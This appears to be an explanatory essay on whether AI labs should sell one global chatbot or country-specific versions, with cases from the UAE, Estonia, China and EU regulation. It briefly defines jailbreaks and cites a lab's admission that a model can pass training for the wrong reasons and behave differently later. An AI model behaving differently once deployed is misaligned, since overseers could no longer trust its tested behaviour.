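# One Global AI Model or a Different One for Each Country: What the Market Rewards

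## The choice an AI lab faces in each country

An AI lab is a company that trains large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A lab usually sells the same few models nearly everywhere. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week in October 2026, and OpenAI was selling ads on it in 89 countries. Those countries have different speech laws, and their majorities hold different views on moral and political questions. The lab therefore has to decide whether to give users in different countries the same answers.

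A model's *values* are the stable pattern in what it asserts, favours, refuses and leaves out on questions where people disagree. Researchers often measure one part of that pattern, *slant*, which is a lean towards one political side that readers or tests detect in its answers. A *global model* has the same values in every country, whatever language it answers in. A *local version* is a model or service whose values someone has changed for one country or region.

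Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether gay couples should have the right to marry. In a country with no restriction on the subject, the chatbot sets out the law and the main arguments. In a country that bans the promotion of homosexuality, the lab has four options. It can give the same answer and accept the legal risk. It can give whatever part of the answer the law allows, with a notice that something is missing and why, or only the notice if the law allows nothing. It can make the model answer differently, for instance by presenting the official view as settled, without telling users that people elsewhere get a different answer. Or it can stay out of the country.

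Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI was planning two of these products for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The public would get the ordinary ChatGPT, with notices where Emirati law prohibits certain content. The government would get a separate version, which OpenAI was building with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate whose chairman is also the country's national security adviser. One person who had worked on that version told Albergotti that the UAE hoped it would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The details were still undecided in February 2026. China is an example of no service, since neither ChatGPT nor Claude is available there, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*.

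### Where values can be changed

A lab can intervene at several stages between the raw text a model learns from and the words a user reads. Earlier changes affect the model more deeply and usually cost more.

The earliest is the training text. A model is a large set of numbers, its *weights*, which the lab adjusts until the model can predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. The choice of writing determines what the model learns and which associations it makes most readily. Changing the text for one country means training another model, and Albergotti reports that OpenAI does not do this for local markets because it would cost too much. Apple did train a model for China, with support from the Chinese technology group Alibaba, though Reuters could not establish what Apple's model would do alongside Alibaba's.

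*Post-training* comes after the model has learned from its main body of text. The lab shows the model examples of good answers, scores its attempts and adjusts the weights again. Most of what users would recognise as the model's character comes from this stage, including what it refuses and how readily it takes a side. The lab controls post-training, unless it has released an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Changes made in post-training apply in every conversation. But the model retains what it learned earlier, and users sometimes reach it with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around restrictions.

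Post-training is also imprecise. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can teach a model behaviour the company did not intend, and that a model can produce the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. A lab that trained its model to say less about one subject in one country would have to check whether its answers on other subjects had changed.

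An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without retraining the whole model. It can change behaviour about as deeply as other post-training can. Whoever runs the model controls the adapter, so the lab can load it for users in one country but not for others. Albergotti writes that OpenAI "adds new layers" to its model for local markets, which may describe an adapter, but the wording is too vague to be sure.

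The *system prompt* consists of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It leaves the weights alone, a person can rewrite it in minutes, and it works only as far as the model obeys it. Several parties share control. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document on how the company wants its models to behave, instructions have ranks:

- *Root* rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation, OpenAI included.
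- *System* rules come only from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age.
- *Developer* instructions come from businesses that build on the model through OpenAI's programming interface.
- *User* instructions come from the person typing.
- *Guidelines* are defaults that give way to context alone.

A country's rules could thus enter at the system level, if OpenAI writes them, or at the developer level, if a local business does.

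An *output filter* is a separate program that blocks or replaces a model's answers. The company running the service controls it, and that company may not be the lab. A filter doesn't change the model's values, because it acts only after the model has written an answer. Social media companies have filtered posts for years, but a model's answers are harder to filter because the same question can produce different wording each time. Filters also complicate research, since a researcher who tests only the model can miss changes made elsewhere in the product. OpenAI points out that its Model Spec covers the model and not the whole product, which also includes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement.

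Finally, a company can send users' requests to a local partner's model. Apple planned to do this in China from December 2026. According to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026), iPhone users there would be able to use Alibaba's Qwen models through Siri, the writing tools and a camera feature, and Apple would ask permission before sending anything to Qwen. The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model for China* reports that Baidu, another Chinese company, supplies the search technology. Apple chooses the partner and decides which requests to hand over, but the answers to those requests reflect the partner's values, within whatever the Chinese regulator permits. The regulator registered Apple's service in July 2026, roughly 22 months after Apple launched its AI features elsewhere.

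### Four meanings of localisation

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes local relevance as speaking local languages, respecting local laws and reflecting cultural norms and values. It also describes a pilot of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum. These four kinds of change share one name but raise quite different problems.

Language is the least contentious thing to adapt. *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) describes Jais 3, a model from an Abu Dhabi university and the local firm Inception42. The Jais platform can transcribe standard Arabic and the dialects of 19 Arab countries. A model could learn all of those dialects and still give the same answer to every disputed question. Local facts include the Estonian curriculum and which office issues a driving licence. Legal limits ban particular content, and a lab can comply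 by leaving that content out and telling the user. A change of values alters the claims or preferences in the model's answers. The Emirati government's version would involve such a change if it adopted the monarchy's positions.

Changes to fit a country's facts, laws and values overlap. A history syllabus is a local fact, but it also reflects someone's judgement about which events matter and who was to blame. As a rough test, a change is one of values if two people who agreed on the facts and on what the law requires could still object to it.

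Governments often ask for *sovereign AI*, meaning AI that a state builds, controls or has adapted to its own language, law and culture. Such a request may involve any of the four, or none. According to Gulf News' *ChatGPT creator OpenAI has announced a new feature for UAE business users*, OpenAI lets organisations in the UAE store their data inside the country, but this doesn't change the model's answers. The partnership that OpenAI announced with Chile in November 2026 covers public administration, civil servants' skills and startups. The number of deals a lab has with governments is therefore a poor measure of how many local versions it makes.

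### Who makes the change

Businesses can also localise a lab's model through developer instructions. OpenAI has published limits on what localisation may change in ChatGPT, which it encourages but does not require developers to follow. It justifies this latitude by predicting that developers who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will be less competitive. That prediction is plausible for a shopping assistant but much less so for a ministry's chatbot, because citizens who need the ministry cannot switch to a competitor.

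A state can also do the work without the lab's help. Kiril Evtimov, G42's chief technology officer, argued that countries could rely on open-source models for particular uses, such as government services, when other costs grow too high (Fortune, 2025). Individual users can also change a model's behaviour for themselves, which is called *personalisation*. Under OpenAI's rules, objectivity is a default that a user can override by explicitly asking for another point of view.

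A lab's revenue and costs depend partly on who adapts the model. If a bank or ministry writes its own instructions for the lab's model, the lab sells the underlying service and the customer pays for most of the adaptation. If the ministry instead downloads another developer's open-weight model, the lab earns nothing.

### When a local version pays

A lab that cares only about profit should make a local version for a market *m* when the version brings in more than it costs, counting the harm it does to sales elsewhere. In symbols, the condition is:

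dR > kF + sQ + L

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| dR | gross profit per year that the version gains or saves in market *m*, before the extra serving cost below |
| F | cost of making and testing the version for one release of the model |
| k | number of releases per year |
| s | extra cost of serving one unit of use |
| Q | units of use per year in market *m* |
| L | losses per year that the version causes in other markets |

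dR depends on what would happen without the version. If the government would otherwise block the service, dR is the lab's entire gross profit in that country. If the government would only complain, dR may be close to zero. Rivals also affect dR. In May 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), OpenAI's willingness to customise ChatGPT was an important factor for countries choosing between American and Chinese systems.

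Apple's case gives some idea of how much revenue can be at stake. PYMNTS's *Apple Reportedly Links With Alibaba for Chinese AI Rollout* reports that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, told investors the iPhone 16 sold better in markets where Apple's AI features were available. Apple's sales in China fell 11.1% that quarter, to $18.51 billion. Cook's comparison cannot separate the effect of the missing AI features from that of the recovery of local rivals such as Huawei, but even 1% of that quarter's sales in China is about $185 million. Few AI labs have a phone business to protect, so their dR in China would be different.

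When the buyer is a state, it may offer a lab much that gross profit leaves out. Abu Dhabi signed several agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi and Emirati investment in American data centres. A G42-backed investment firm also bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. Nothing in these accounts makes the money conditional on a version with different values, but a lab's managers would still have the money in mind when a state asked for one.

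The largest cost term depends on the stage at which the lab intervenes. New training text makes F enormous. A system prompt is cheap to write, so its F is mostly testing, but the model processes it in every conversation, which adds to s. A filter that checks every answer also adds to s. Using a partner's model shifts most of F to the partner, who will probably want a share of dR in return.

L is the hardest term to estimate. Albergotti names bad press as the immediate risk when companies like OpenAI censor content around the world. The Next Web expects Apple to face scrutiny from American lawmakers, who have already warned it against using Chinese memory chips. L probably depends heavily on which product the lab chose. A notice discloses the restriction from the start, whereas a silent change can cause damage years later, when a journalist asks the same question from two countries and publishes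 both answers. One local version may also prompt the next government to ask for its own, which the condition does not capture because it treats each market separately.

The three positions below differ on the size of these terms. Supporters of one global model expect the right-hand side to be larger in almost every country. Their argument rests mainly on L and on kF, which recurs with every release. Together kF and sQ make up the *cost of differentiation*, the extra cost of keeping two or more versions of a product. When that cost is high, a firm may find it cheaper to follow one large market's rules everywhere. The spread of European Union rules abroad for this reason is called the *Brussels Effect*. If most labs reason this way, models' values will become more alike, a result called *homogenisation*.

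Supporters of national versions think dR can outweigh everything on the right, because governments can credibly threaten to shut a service out or can offer enough business as customers. They predict *fragmentation*, in which values grow more different from country to country.

The remaining position is that labs should fit models to people instead of countries. Its supporters expect dR, the extra revenue from a national version, to be small because people within a country disagree with one another. A national version would suit many of them badly, and a global model that each user can adjust would already earn most of that revenue. This argument works when dR comes from users' preferences. But personalisation does not remove dR that comes from a government's threat to block the service, because the government may object to the answers that some of its citizens would choose.

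## The case for one global model

A lab that sells one model everywhere can spread the cost of developing it over users in every country. It spends a huge sum before anyone can use the model, but after that, another copy costs almost nothing and another user costs only the computing time needed to answer them. A company that trains a model for one country has to earn back the whole development cost there.

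A local version costs less than a model built from scratch, because the lab can start from one it has already trained. But the lab still has to adapt and test the version at every release, and that cost is the kF in the condition above. Small countries are the least likely to get a version because they have fewer users to spread this cost over. Suppose, with invented figures, that adapting and testing one version costs $2 million and the lab releases four models a year. The yearly cost of $8 million comes to 20 cents per user in a country with 40 million users, and $20 per user in a country with 400,000.

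Each separate version also costs money to maintain. OpenAI checks its models against its Model Spec with a suite of test scenarios, and it concedes that training can't cover every situation. A version with different values would need its own specification and list of correct answers. When engineers fix a fault in the main model, they would also have to check whether the fix works in each version. With 30 versions and four releases a year, they would have to run 120 extra rounds of testing annually.

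### Levitt's washing machines

The best-known argument for selling one product everywhere comes from Theodore Levitt, who taught marketing at Harvard Business School. In *The globalization of markets* (1983), he argued that people around the world would give up their local preferences for a good, reliable product at a low price. His main example was Hoover Ltd, which made washing machines in Britain.

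In the 1960s Hoover asked households in several European countries what they wanted from an automatic washing machine. The British wanted to load it from the top, the Germans wanted a steel drum and a fast spin, and the Italians wanted something small and brightly coloured. Meeting just a few of these wishes would have added $18.20 to the cost of each machine, including $7.70 for a water heater. Levitt thought Hoover should instead have sold one plain machine everywhere for less than $280 and spent the savings on service and advertising. The cheapest leading local brands cost $308 in Britain and $316 in West Germany. He cited the simple, low-powered Italian machines that were gaining market share in every country, including West Germany, as evidence.

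Levitt's example is less one-sided than he made it sound. West Germany's best-selling machine was also by far its most expensive, and it suited German tastes ideally. Levitt credited heavy advertising for its success, but good design for local customers could explain it just as well. In 1984 he told the Financial Times that he was "of course" exaggerating and that the world's wants had not really become the same.

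His argument needs adjusting for AI, because many people pay nothing for a chatbot and a lab cannot win them over with a lower price. It can offer them a more capable model, built partly with money it did not spend on local versions. If the argument holds, a user in Jakarta will accept a chatbot whose assumptions seem slightly foreign, as long as it writes code or explains a blood test better than the local one. OpenAI similarly tells governments that few countries can develop the most advanced models themselves, so the rest do better to adapt the best one available.

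Levitt also anticipated the main technical objection. Some people in the early 1980s expected computer-controlled factories to turn out many varieties of a product as cheaply as one. He replied that every manufacturer could buy the same equipment, so the one with the narrowest range would still have the lowest costs. The same logic applies to adapters and system prompts, but the saving may be tiny if each extra version needs only a page of instructions and some testing.

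The standard reply to Levitt is that national differences have lasted. In *The Hard Reality of Semiglobalization*, Pankaj Ghemawat collected ten measures of how international the world was in the mid-2000s. They averaged about 10%. Only 3% of telephone minutes crossed a border, and exports came to 27% of world output. He also showed that the American retailer Walmart made money in Canada, Mexico, Britain and Puerto Rico in 2004 but lost money in five more distant markets, including Germany and South Korea.

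Ghemawat says cultural differences matter most for products that contain a lot of language, such as television programmes, or that bear on national identity. He says governments get most involved in industries that supply them or affect national security. A chatbot can fit all of these descriptions. But he also advises companies that spend heavily on research, as AI labs do, to spread that spending across countries. Together, these points suggest sharing the expensive part of the product and varying the rest as cheaply as possible, for instance by using modular designs or leaving adaptation to partners and users. Apple's use of Qwen in China follows that pattern.

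### What the labs have promised

OpenAI has committed to something close to a global model for ChatGPT. In February 2026 it said that localisation may affect language or tone but cannot change "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, the response will show what type of information is missing and why, and anything added will also be marked. A month later OpenAI described a further commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products.

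OpenAI's stricter promises, about balance and marked omissions, bind only the products it offers directly to consumers. Businesses that build on its models, and organisations that run ChatGPT for their own members, may depart from those promises within the company's usage policies. OpenAI's red lines apply to every deployment, including those it makes with governments through a programme called OpenAI for Countries. Under them, it will not let anyone use its models for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation or "eroding participation in civic processes", and it commits to protecting privacy.

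A version for a government, like the one planned for the UAE, would probably fall outside the stricter promises, leaving only the red lines to limit its politics. If a ministry's chatbot praised the ruling family and never mentioned jailed critics, the ban on manipulation could apply, but OpenAI would decide whether it did. OpenAI says in the Model Spec that users can always get a transparent experience from its consumer products. That helps a citizen who gets a one-sided answer from a ministry only if ChatGPT is available there and the citizen suspects that there is more to know.

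OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec leaves another gap by saying that localisation should never override its more binding principles, "except as it relates to legal compliance". OpenAI should therefore refuse a government that merely asks for a kinder account of its history, but a government that passes a law may get at least part of what it wants, with a label attached.

Even so, a public promise is commercially useful. A lab can turn down one government without singling it out, because every other government gets the same answer. Giving in also becomes riskier, because a broken promise would draw more press coverage than a setting nobody knew about. OpenAI's Model Spec lists three aims, one of which is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. Silent censorship would reduce the legal risk in one country but increase the reputational risk everywhere else, so OpenAI has a business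 reason to prefer visible omissions.

Other labs have described how a model should treat people who disagree. Anthropic, in the constitution for Claude it published in January 2026, asks the model to be fair across deep moral and political divides, to keep its own views on the most divisive issues to itself by default, and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. Google says its Gemini app should give a range of views to someone who asks for an opinion without giving their own. These defaults for conversations fall well short of a promise to keep the model the same in every country.

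### Whose values a single model would carry

Someone has to choose a global model's values. OpenAI accepts that deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" involves value judgements, and that a more intelligent model would still require them. Anyone at the company can propose changes to the Model Spec, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and people from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI also takes suggestions from the public. This is an unusually open way to design a product, but the people who make the final decision work for and answer to a company in one country.

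Supporters of a global model reply that its values can be mostly about procedure. The model should state the facts, describe the main positions fairly and leave the conclusion to the user. People who agree on little else can accept such a model, much as they accept a good encyclopedia. A single public specification also lets outsiders check whether the lab intended a strange answer. If a lab had 50 specifications, few people would read more than one.

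But a model can't use procedure to determine which questions are open. A chatbot that sets out both sides of the gay marriage question from the first section treats it as one on which reasonable people may differ. Some religious users think the question was settled long ago, and some secular users think it was settled the other way and find a list of arguments against equal rights insulting. Both groups will see bias in an answer that its author considers balanced. Governments also dispute facts, such as where a border runs or who carried out a massacre, and the model has to answer questions about those too.

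Tone is also hard to separate from substance. A model's choice to call a military action an "invasion" or an "operation" implies a judgment about who was in the wrong, though it could be mistaken for a choice of tone. A lab that translates its model's answers into 50 languages will make thousands of such choices.

Although a global model is not neutral, it has the advantage of consistency, which people can verify by asking the same question from two countries. This consistency is worth money to a lab if users prefer a chatbot with somewhat foreign values to one that their own government might have adjusted.

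### Why one market's rules can spread

The Brussels Effect, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named in 2012, pushes labs towards one global model, even though each new national law seems to push them towards another local version. In its *de facto* form, companies change what they sell outside the EU to follow EU rules, and in its *de jure* form, other governments copy the EU's law. The *de facto* form is the one that mainly affects how many versions a lab decides to make.

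Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, worked out when this would happen for AI, while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. In their model a company first decides whether to stay in the EU at all. If it stays, it decides whether to sell its EU-compliant product elsewhere or to keep a second product for the rest of the world. Slightly simplified, one product is more profitable when:

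C > (Rn − Rc) + (Vc − Vn)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | fixed cost of keeping a second product, including duplicated work and separate paperwork for other countries |
| Rn, Rc | revenue outside the EU from the non-compliant and the compliant product |
| Vn, Vc | running costs of meeting the rules outside the EU with each product |

The first bracket is the revenue the company loses because customers elsewhere like the compliant product less. The second is the extra running cost of following EU rules where no law requires it.

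Many of the EU's rules take little away from customers elsewhere. A customer in Brazil does not mind if a company keeps better records or tests its software more carefully, and may even take EU compliance as a sign of quality. But if one country bans a model from discussing a subject and the lab drops that subject everywhere, users in other countries lose something they can notice. The Brussels Effect is therefore a better argument for using one set of safety and documentation procedures than for giving the model the same values in every country.

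Siegmann and Anderljung name five factors that make a single product more likely, and most of them look weaker when the rules concern values:

- *Market size.* They put the EU's share of the world AI market at no less than 15%, too much for most companies to abandon. Few other places with strong views on chatbots' answers have that much weight.
- *Stringency.* A product that meets the strictest rules can be sold everywhere, provided the rules are compatible. Speech laws often are not, since one country may require a statement that another forbids.
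- *Regulatory capacity.* Expert regulators write rules that companies can follow at reasonable cost, and they catch companies that don't.
- *Inelastic demand.* Buyers keep buying when compliance makes the product dearer or somewhat worse.
- *Cost of differentiation.* The more a second version costs, the more attractive a single product becomes.

The last factor depends largely on how early in development the two versions have to split, a point Siegmann and Anderljung call the fork. A rule about training data can force an early fork, after which the company has to train two models and loses much of its economy of scale. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves as machines allows a late fork, because the company can add a line of text for European users. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of Tesla, which responded to revised European rules on driver assistance with a software update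 that reduced what Autopilot could do there, while leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged.

Most ways of changing a model's values, including post-training, adapters, system prompts and filters, are late forks because they come after the most expensive step. On this theory, a lab that has to change its model's politics for one country has little technical reason to change them for everyone. The lab would need to know which users the law covers, but Siegmann and Anderljung expected this to cost little, since a company can usually go by a user's internet address.

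Offering different versions in different countries can still damage a company's reputation. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that customers criticise companies for double standards, as happened to Nestlé over more hazardous products in developing countries, and that employees of technology companies have protested against their employers before. This damage is part of L, the losses that a version causes in other markets. For a lab whose versions are cheap to make, L may be the main reason not to make them.

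After large technology companies agreed a code on illegal hate speech with the EU, Google and Facebook applied it worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that this is easier in a market with a few large firms, because they can all adopt the same standard and none is left at a disadvantage. It probably also helped that the companies could defend the code's requirements to most of their users, which they could not do with a ban on criticising a king.

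### Why China's rules were not expected to spread

Siegmann and Anderljung expected China's rules to be less likely than the EU's to spread abroad, even though China has a large market and may regulate private companies more strictly. Many global companies already made a separate product for China, so a new Chinese rule would affect only that product. Companies that applied Chinese censorship abroad would also damage their reputations. Most of the big Chinese technology companies sold mainly at home, and exceptions such as TikTok's owner ByteDance tended to run separate products abroad.

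This has largely held for American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in China, and Apple is using a partner's model there. But Siegmann and Anderljung left open another way for Chinese rules to spread abroad, through exports by Chinese firms, and open-weight models are one such export. Even if American labs change nothing, a Chinese developer that trains a model to meet its government's rules and then releases the weights may pass some of those rules on to foreign users, at least until somebody retrains the model.

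### The forecast after the AI Act

Other researchers doubted from the start that the AI Act would spread as widely as the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (Brookings, 2022), Alex Engler expected the Act to influence AI development and legislation around the world but thought the Brussels Effect would be limited. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that the GDPR spread partly because worldwide platforms find it hard to separate European users' data from everyone else's, whereas AI models are more like plug-ins, which customers can swap and suppliers can tailor to each market. Governments are also major customers, so they can ask suppliers directly for what they want.

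Crum also expected the AI market to stay more fragmented than the market for internet platforms. That looks less certain for chatbots, because so many people use ChatGPT. But concentration does not necessarily favour a single product. A company with that many users can coordinate with its few rivals on one standard, and can also afford to make many versions.

By November 2025, politics had weakened the forecast further. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Charles Mok argues that rivalry between the United States and China has left Europe with less influence over AI than over earlier digital services. He also says that many countries now want language models trained on their own languages and cultures. A product designed to comply with European rules will not satisfy a government that wants such a model, however strict those rules are.

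Few governments had copied the Act when Anda Bologa surveyed them for CEPA, an American think tank. Peru had laws that resembled it, and Norway was adopting it. Canada and Brazil had drafted similar bills but not passed them. South Korea adopted the EU's risk terminology but set its maximum fine at 30 million won, about €21,000, whereas the EU can fine companies up to 7% of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches. Britain, Japan and Singapore chose lighter rules.

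The best recent evidence for the Brussels Effect comes from company disclosures. The Thomson Reuters Foundation collected data on 2,973 companies worldwide and found that 47% of those citing the AI Act were headquartered outside the EU, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article from June 2026, adds that the United States was the largest source of these companies. It predicts that many firms will adopt the Act as their global benchmark because they will find separate systems of AI governance too complex and risky to run.

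I would expect much the same figure without any Brussels Effect.

A foreign company that sells AI in Europe has to follow the Act there and has good reason to mention it to investors, whatever it sells elsewhere. The figure also depends on how many of the 2,973 companies were European. A better test would compare the same company's product inside and outside the EU. The Brussels Times reports contrary evidence from earlier digital laws, under which some American firms redesigned only their European services or made versions just for Europe.

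### Staying out

A company that doesn't want to build a second version or apply one market's rules everywhere can stay out of that market or enter it later. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the AI Act to lead some developers to launch elsewhere first and take on the cost of EU compliance later. They thought small companies would be more likely to hold back than large ones with established legal departments.

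Some of the largest companies have also delayed or withheld AI products in the EU. Google opened its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries in May 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones about five months after American ones. Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. In 2024, Meta released Llama 3.2 under a licence that denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the versions that could interpret images.

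These disputes show that a company can use delay to put off choosing between changing its product for everyone and building another one. It loses a few months of profit in that market but learns how strictly the regulator will enforce the rules. None of the disputes was about a model's values, though, and none arose mainly from the AI Act.

When a lab committed to one set of values refuses a government's demand, the refusal is believable because the lab is willing to leave the market. The EU is too large for most labs to give up for long, so they will usually look for a way to comply. A small country that demands a different political line has less bargaining power, because the lab loses little by leaving, while the country's users and businesses lose a service they may depend on. The government is in a stronger position if it can offer a large contract or turn to another supplier.

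## The case for national versions

Supporters of national versions argue that a model reflects a culture, through both its training text and the choices its developer made in post-training. A country that imports a foreign model also imports those choices, and its government may prefer to make some of them itself.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country should produce its own AI, because it "codifies your culture". Arthur Mensch, who runs the French lab Mistral, told The New York Times two months later that models shape how people understand the world, and that French and American values differ in subtle but important ways. Both men have a commercial interest in this argument, since Nvidia sells more chips if fifty governments build data centres than if they all rent from a few American companies,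 and Mistral could win European customers who worry about American values.

Researchers with no model to sell have raised the same worry. In 2026 the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics examined the chatbot that Estonia gives its upper secondary students, for the foundation that runs the programme. The AI Leap Risk Assessment lists 12 risks. One is "value drift", in which an app controlled by an outside company conveys values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. Another is that an app with too little Estonian material could weaken the country's language and culture. The researchers did not claim that either had happened.

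A model's values could change from one release to the next without anyone at the lab intending it. A lab may release several models a year, and a ministry that approved one may not notice that the next one answers history questions differently. A national version would at least give the ministry a specification to test each release against.

### What governments mean by sovereignty

Most of what governments call sovereign AI has little to do with a model's values. Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, sorted their motives roughly by region: European governments want to keep personal data at home, governments in the Middle East and much of Asia want a local industry, and smaller economies fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off. Pak-Sun Ting, the founder of Hong Kong's Votee AI, told Gordon that nobody wants to be "tethered to anybody else who can turn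 it off".

If a country wants its data kept local, a lab can run its ordinary model on computers there. In *OpenAI for Australia*, OpenAI uses the phrase "sovereign AI infrastructure" for a planned partnership with the data-centre company NEXTDC. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, called the Abu Dhabi computing cluster "a new standard for digital sovereignty" in *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025). He said the cluster will connect Emirati agencies and businesses to the world's most advanced models, which are mostly American.

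The fear of a cut-off is much harder for a foreign lab to address. A version of ChatGPT that followed Estonian customs perfectly would still stop working if OpenAI withdrew it, whether by choice or on the American government's orders. A government worried about this needs weights it can run itself, so it is more likely to spend money on a domestic or open-weight model than on a lab's national version.

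Microsoft's responsible AI leaders describe sovereignty as giving priority to local languages, culture and values rather than building isolated national alternatives, according to Chang (2026) in *Microsoft promotes AI sovereignty through local data*. This definition is convenient for Microsoft, which would lose business to those alternatives, but it also describes something a lab can sell.

### Why a government may pay when users won't

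A user who wants a chatbot to share her country's outlook has little reason to pay extra for it, because she can tell the chatbot what she wants and cares mainly about the answers she gets herself. A government cares about the answers all its citizens get, so it may pay far more for a national version than those citizens would pay combined.

The invented version in the earlier example costs a lab $8 million a year, or $20 for each user in a small country. A single government contract with a gross profit of $10 million would cover that cost, but only if the government would have refused the ordinary model. If it would have bought the ordinary model anyway, at a gross profit of $7 million, then dR is only $3 million and the version loses money. A lab therefore has to work out whether a minister who asks for different values would refuse a model without them.

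Governments also have powers that ordinary customers lack. They can block a service, supply land and electricity for data centres, invest in the lab through a state fund, or pay for a rival. They can also sign up a whole population at once. In May 2026, Malta agreed to give its citizens free ChatGPT Plus, normally a paid subscription (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*).

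Money can also flow from the AI company to the country. *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*, a press release from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), puts OpenAI's commitment there at more than S$300 million. The agreement covers a laboratory, training for local talent and wider access to AI, none of which requires a model with Singaporean values. A government in a strong bargaining position may prefer to ask for jobs instead.

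### OpenAI and G42

The UAE has nearly all of these powers and has come closest to getting a national version of an American chatbot. OpenAI and G42 have been partners since October 2023, when their chief executives signed an agreement (Cabral, 2023, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI teams up with Abu Dhabi's G42 in Middle East*). G42 already had its own open Arabic model, Jais, by then.

Albergotti's report on the version for the UAE appeared in Semafor on February 6, 2026. His sources differ in weight:

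| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| The government will use the version | OpenAI officials |
| It will accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions | unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| The UAE hopes that it will follow the monarchy's political line | one unnamed person who worked on the project |
| The public will keep the global ChatGPT, with notices where the law restricts content | Albergotti's account of OpenAI's plans |

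So the most controversial claim rests on one person's account of what the customer hoped for. OpenAI may have agreed to it, refused it or not yet decided. In its own statement on localisation, published the same day, OpenAI wrote that governments wanted sovereign AI "they can build with us" and named Estonia as its pilot, but did not mention the UAE.

The writer Issandr Amrani, sharing Albergotti's report, called it odd that the UAE would want an adapted ChatGPT when it has its own models, and asked why. A plausible reason, given in the report, is that only the United States and China can build the most advanced models. By adapting ChatGPT, the UAE could have a frontier model, some say over its answers, and a supplier that depends on Emirati money.

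Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother, chairs G42 and runs the country's biggest sovereign wealth fund. MGX, a fund backed by G42, bought its OpenAI shares at a $500 billion valuation. When Albergotti wrote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was trying to raise another $50 billion. By November, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

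OpenAI gives up shares in return for the investment, so the money isn't profit, but an $8 million version would be a cheap way to keep such an investor happy. The UAE is a poor guide to what most countries could obtain, because few governments can be a lab's customer, landlord and shareholder at once.

OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on November 2, 2026:

- ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's models throughout its operations.
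- Mubadala, a state investor, will use them to find investments and assess risk.
- The emirate's government will use them to check applications for permits and certificates against its regulations.
- Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will work with OpenAI for five years to bring its models to government, businesses and schools.

The third of these shows that much government work involves little politics. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that officials turn a set of rules into a form AI systems can read, the model checks an application against them, and an official makes the decision. The first pilot deals with food imports, and a model does not need political views to check whether a shipment of frozen chicken has the right certificate.

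The state news agency's account of the deals, which Gulf News published as *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), does not mention a model with Emirati politics. The five-year agreement would be a natural way to deliver one, since it covers government use and combines OpenAI's models with Inception42's services. The agreement could equally mean the project has shrunk to good Arabic and local hosting.

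Local hosting already limits what Emirati customers can use. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* describes a service that runs OpenAI's models only on chips inside the country. It supported only GPT-5.2, which is older than the GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI launched in September 2026, and it lacked image generation and several other features. A national version with different values could fall behind in the same way.

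The UAE has avoided relying on OpenAI alone. Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026) describes a federal platform where ministries can build and run AI systems. Its first 17 partners include Microsoft, Google Cloud and Arabic.AI, a local company with its own language models. The government wants AI agents in half of its sectors, services and processes within two years, so these suppliers are competing for a lot of work.

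### Estonia's tutor and Chile's memorandum

Estonia has had a national version of ChatGPT in its schools since January 2026. The education ministry, the University of Tartu and OpenAI built it together. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a student who asks the ordinary ChatGPT for an essay on Greek gods gets a polished one, but a student using the Estonian app first has to explain what the essay is for. The app answers only in Estonian, except in language lessons. The team tests it continuously against 19 criteria from educational psychologists, such as whether it gets students to explain their reasoning.

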